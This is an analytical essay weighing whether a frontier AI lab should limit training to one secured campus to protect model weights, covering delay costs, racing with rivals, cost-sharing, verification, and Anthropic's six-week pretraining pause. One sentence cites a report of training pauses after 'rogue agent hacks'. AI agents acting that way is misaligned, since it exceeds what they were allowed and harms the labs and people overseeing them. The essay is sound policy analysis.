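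A lab that releases its model six months after a rival may lose customers whose payments would have helped it rent chips the following year. It may also struggle to hire, because many researchers want to work on the best model. Large companies such as Google can use their other businesses to cover lost revenue, at least for a while, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on AI sales and on investors who expect them to stay near the front.

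It is hard to say which set of reasons will matter more. For the next run or two, the delay is probably shorter than the formula gives, because a training run uses less than a lab's whole fleet of chips. If AI takes over most research before the end of the decade, even a small shortfall could matter much more than it does now.

### Handing the lead to a rival

Even a short delay can change who is ahead. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leading US lab delayed by seven months would probably trail its American rivals and might be level with the best Chinese labs. A twenty-month delay would put it behind both.

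The main argument against adopting the limit alone is that the labs most willing to accept burdensome security are probably also more careful in other ways, so if they fall behind, the most powerful models will come from developers who take fewer precautions. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument about stopping AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a company in the lead has more influence on how others behave. Anthropic has also argued that the political system in which the most capable AI is first built will shape the rules for everyone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

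RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used illustrative numbers to make the argument against stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the careful lab moves quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then the careful lab makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But the single-campus limit is much milder than stopping, and it gives the lab some protection in return.

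One reply is that theft can erase a lead too. Suppose a careful lab has a 50% chance of finishing first without the limit and a 30% chance with it. Suppose also that the chance of someone stealing its weights is 60% without the limit and 10% with it. (These are made-up numbers, and one campus alone wouldn't reduce the risk that much while the chips and staff remained vulnerable.) The chance of finishing first and keeping the weights is

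without the limit: 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

with the limit: 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%

The lab is better off with the limit here. If the original risk of theft were only 20%, the lab would have a 40% chance of a safe lead without the limit, and adopting it would be a mistake. The two options are equally good at a theft risk of 46%. A lab's decision therefore depends heavily on its estimate of the theft risk, which it may know little about.

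This reply is weak because several US labs are only a few months apart. However well the careful lab guards its model, a state that can't steal it can steal the second-best, which is almost as good, from a lab with worse security. The careful lab protects only its own small lead, and it may even fall behind and stop being the main target. A single hardened campus would do much more for everyone else if the careful lab were far ahead, or if its closest rivals were equally secure.

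Amodei partly answers the worry about influence in a footnote, where he concedes that a lab that isn't leading can still pull others toward safer practices, though less powerfully. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies then almost always became more interested in that practice. This is only a chief executive's account of his own strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a generally critical commentary, emphasizes the concession because it weakens the case for racing to stay in front. He also agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. A delay of a few months fits within that advantage, but Google's 20 months would not.

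### Who should pay for it

As Nevo argues, other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft, so a lab that pays for the limit alone gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the limit costs a lab $5 billion in lost business and prevents a theft that would have cost the lab $3 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The lab loses $2 billion by adopting it, although society as a whole gains $18 billion. In an ordinary market, the other people who benefit don't have to compensate the lab.

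*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis. It draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked public-private partnerships on AI security sixth among their priorities. The paper notes that a few private labs do most AI development, yet face threats from states that no company can handle alone. It therefore recommends public investment in security measures that labs "cannot justify commercially".

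This support is not fully independent. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a security company that tests and audits AI labs and could profit from the recommendations. Outside reviewers checked the paper with these interests in mind. Nevo is also a senior author. But the economic argument is simple enough that it doesn't depend much on who makes it.

Governments could share the burden. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that defense, intelligence and AI-standards bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and build a prototype in a government facility. This would save each lab from working out the same designs alone. Cash would help pay for guards and buildings, but it wouldn't directly make up for months of delay. A government could offset the delay better by speeding up permits and grid connections for a bigger campus than by paying the lab for lost revenue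 afterward.

A rule that applied to every lab would go further, because no lab would lose ground by being the only one to follow it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research across all developers. Limiting where labs train raises the same incentive problem, though the statement covers only the speed of progress.

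A single-campus rule for everyone would still be far from neutral, because it would rank labs by their largest campus instead of their total computing. Google has more tracked capacity than Anthropic or Meta, but its biggest site has about a fifth as much computing as Colossus 2. By the delay formula, this would put Google almost 16 months behind a lab that could use all of Colossus 2 for one run. Google would have good reason to oppose the rule in 2026, but much less once Goodnight opens. Regulators could make the rule fairer by announcing it several years ahead, so that every lab could plan its next campuses around it.

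Somebody would also have to check compliance. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) like OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on how well models predict text, but warn that developers could game the measure. A campus is harder to hide because satellites can photograph it, but the photographs don't show whether a cable connects it to another campus, so inspectors would need access to the network. Even a well-enforced US rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the size of the US lead would still limit how strict the rule could be.

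### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently gave a small example of a lab accepting a delay alone. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well the model's behavior matches its developers' intentions). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

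This was the second such interruption within months. Anthropic had earlier paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own. So leading labs will sometimes give up several weeks of training without waiting for a common rule. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up this time. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and was using the time for later training stages, as it would have done anyway.

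The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate how much the six-week delay would slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep running experiments during the six weeks, and what they learn will improve the AI model when pretraining begins.

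This supports the idea that a lab can lose some pretraining without losing nearly as much overall progress. The single-campus limit is similar in one respect, since it restricts the largest run and leaves most experiments alone. But the two-to-three-day figure isn't an estimate of the progress a lab would lose under such a limit. Anthropic will presumably use as many chips in January as it would have used in November, whereas under the single-campus limit every new model gets fewer chips than it otherwise would once runs outgrow the campus, and the shortfall may increase with each generation.

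The estimate also measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not a lab's place in the market. If Anthropic released its next model six weeks late, it could lose six weeks of sales to a competitor even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later than otherwise.

Estimates for waiting periods show how much it matters whether a restriction is permanent. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the automation of AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait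 delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

| Restriction | How often it applies | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Once | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | Every new model | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before using new models for research | Every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |

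The 14-day wait is a third as long as Anthropic's pause but causes more than ten times the delay. The difference arises partly because the estimates use different milestones, and partly because a waiting period directly holds back the models that do the research. Much of the rest is probably because the wait repeats. All three estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they don't confirm one another, and an error in that model could affect them all.

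A single-campus limit would fall between these cases. It would apply to every covered model, like a waiting period, but would restrict the size of training runs instead of the use of finished models. The AI Futures Project could estimate more directly how much the limit would slow a lab by capping the largest run in each generation at what one campus can hold, while leaving computing for experiments unchanged. Running the same test with 10% slower researchers would show whether the power limit or the daily restrictions on staff slow a lab more.
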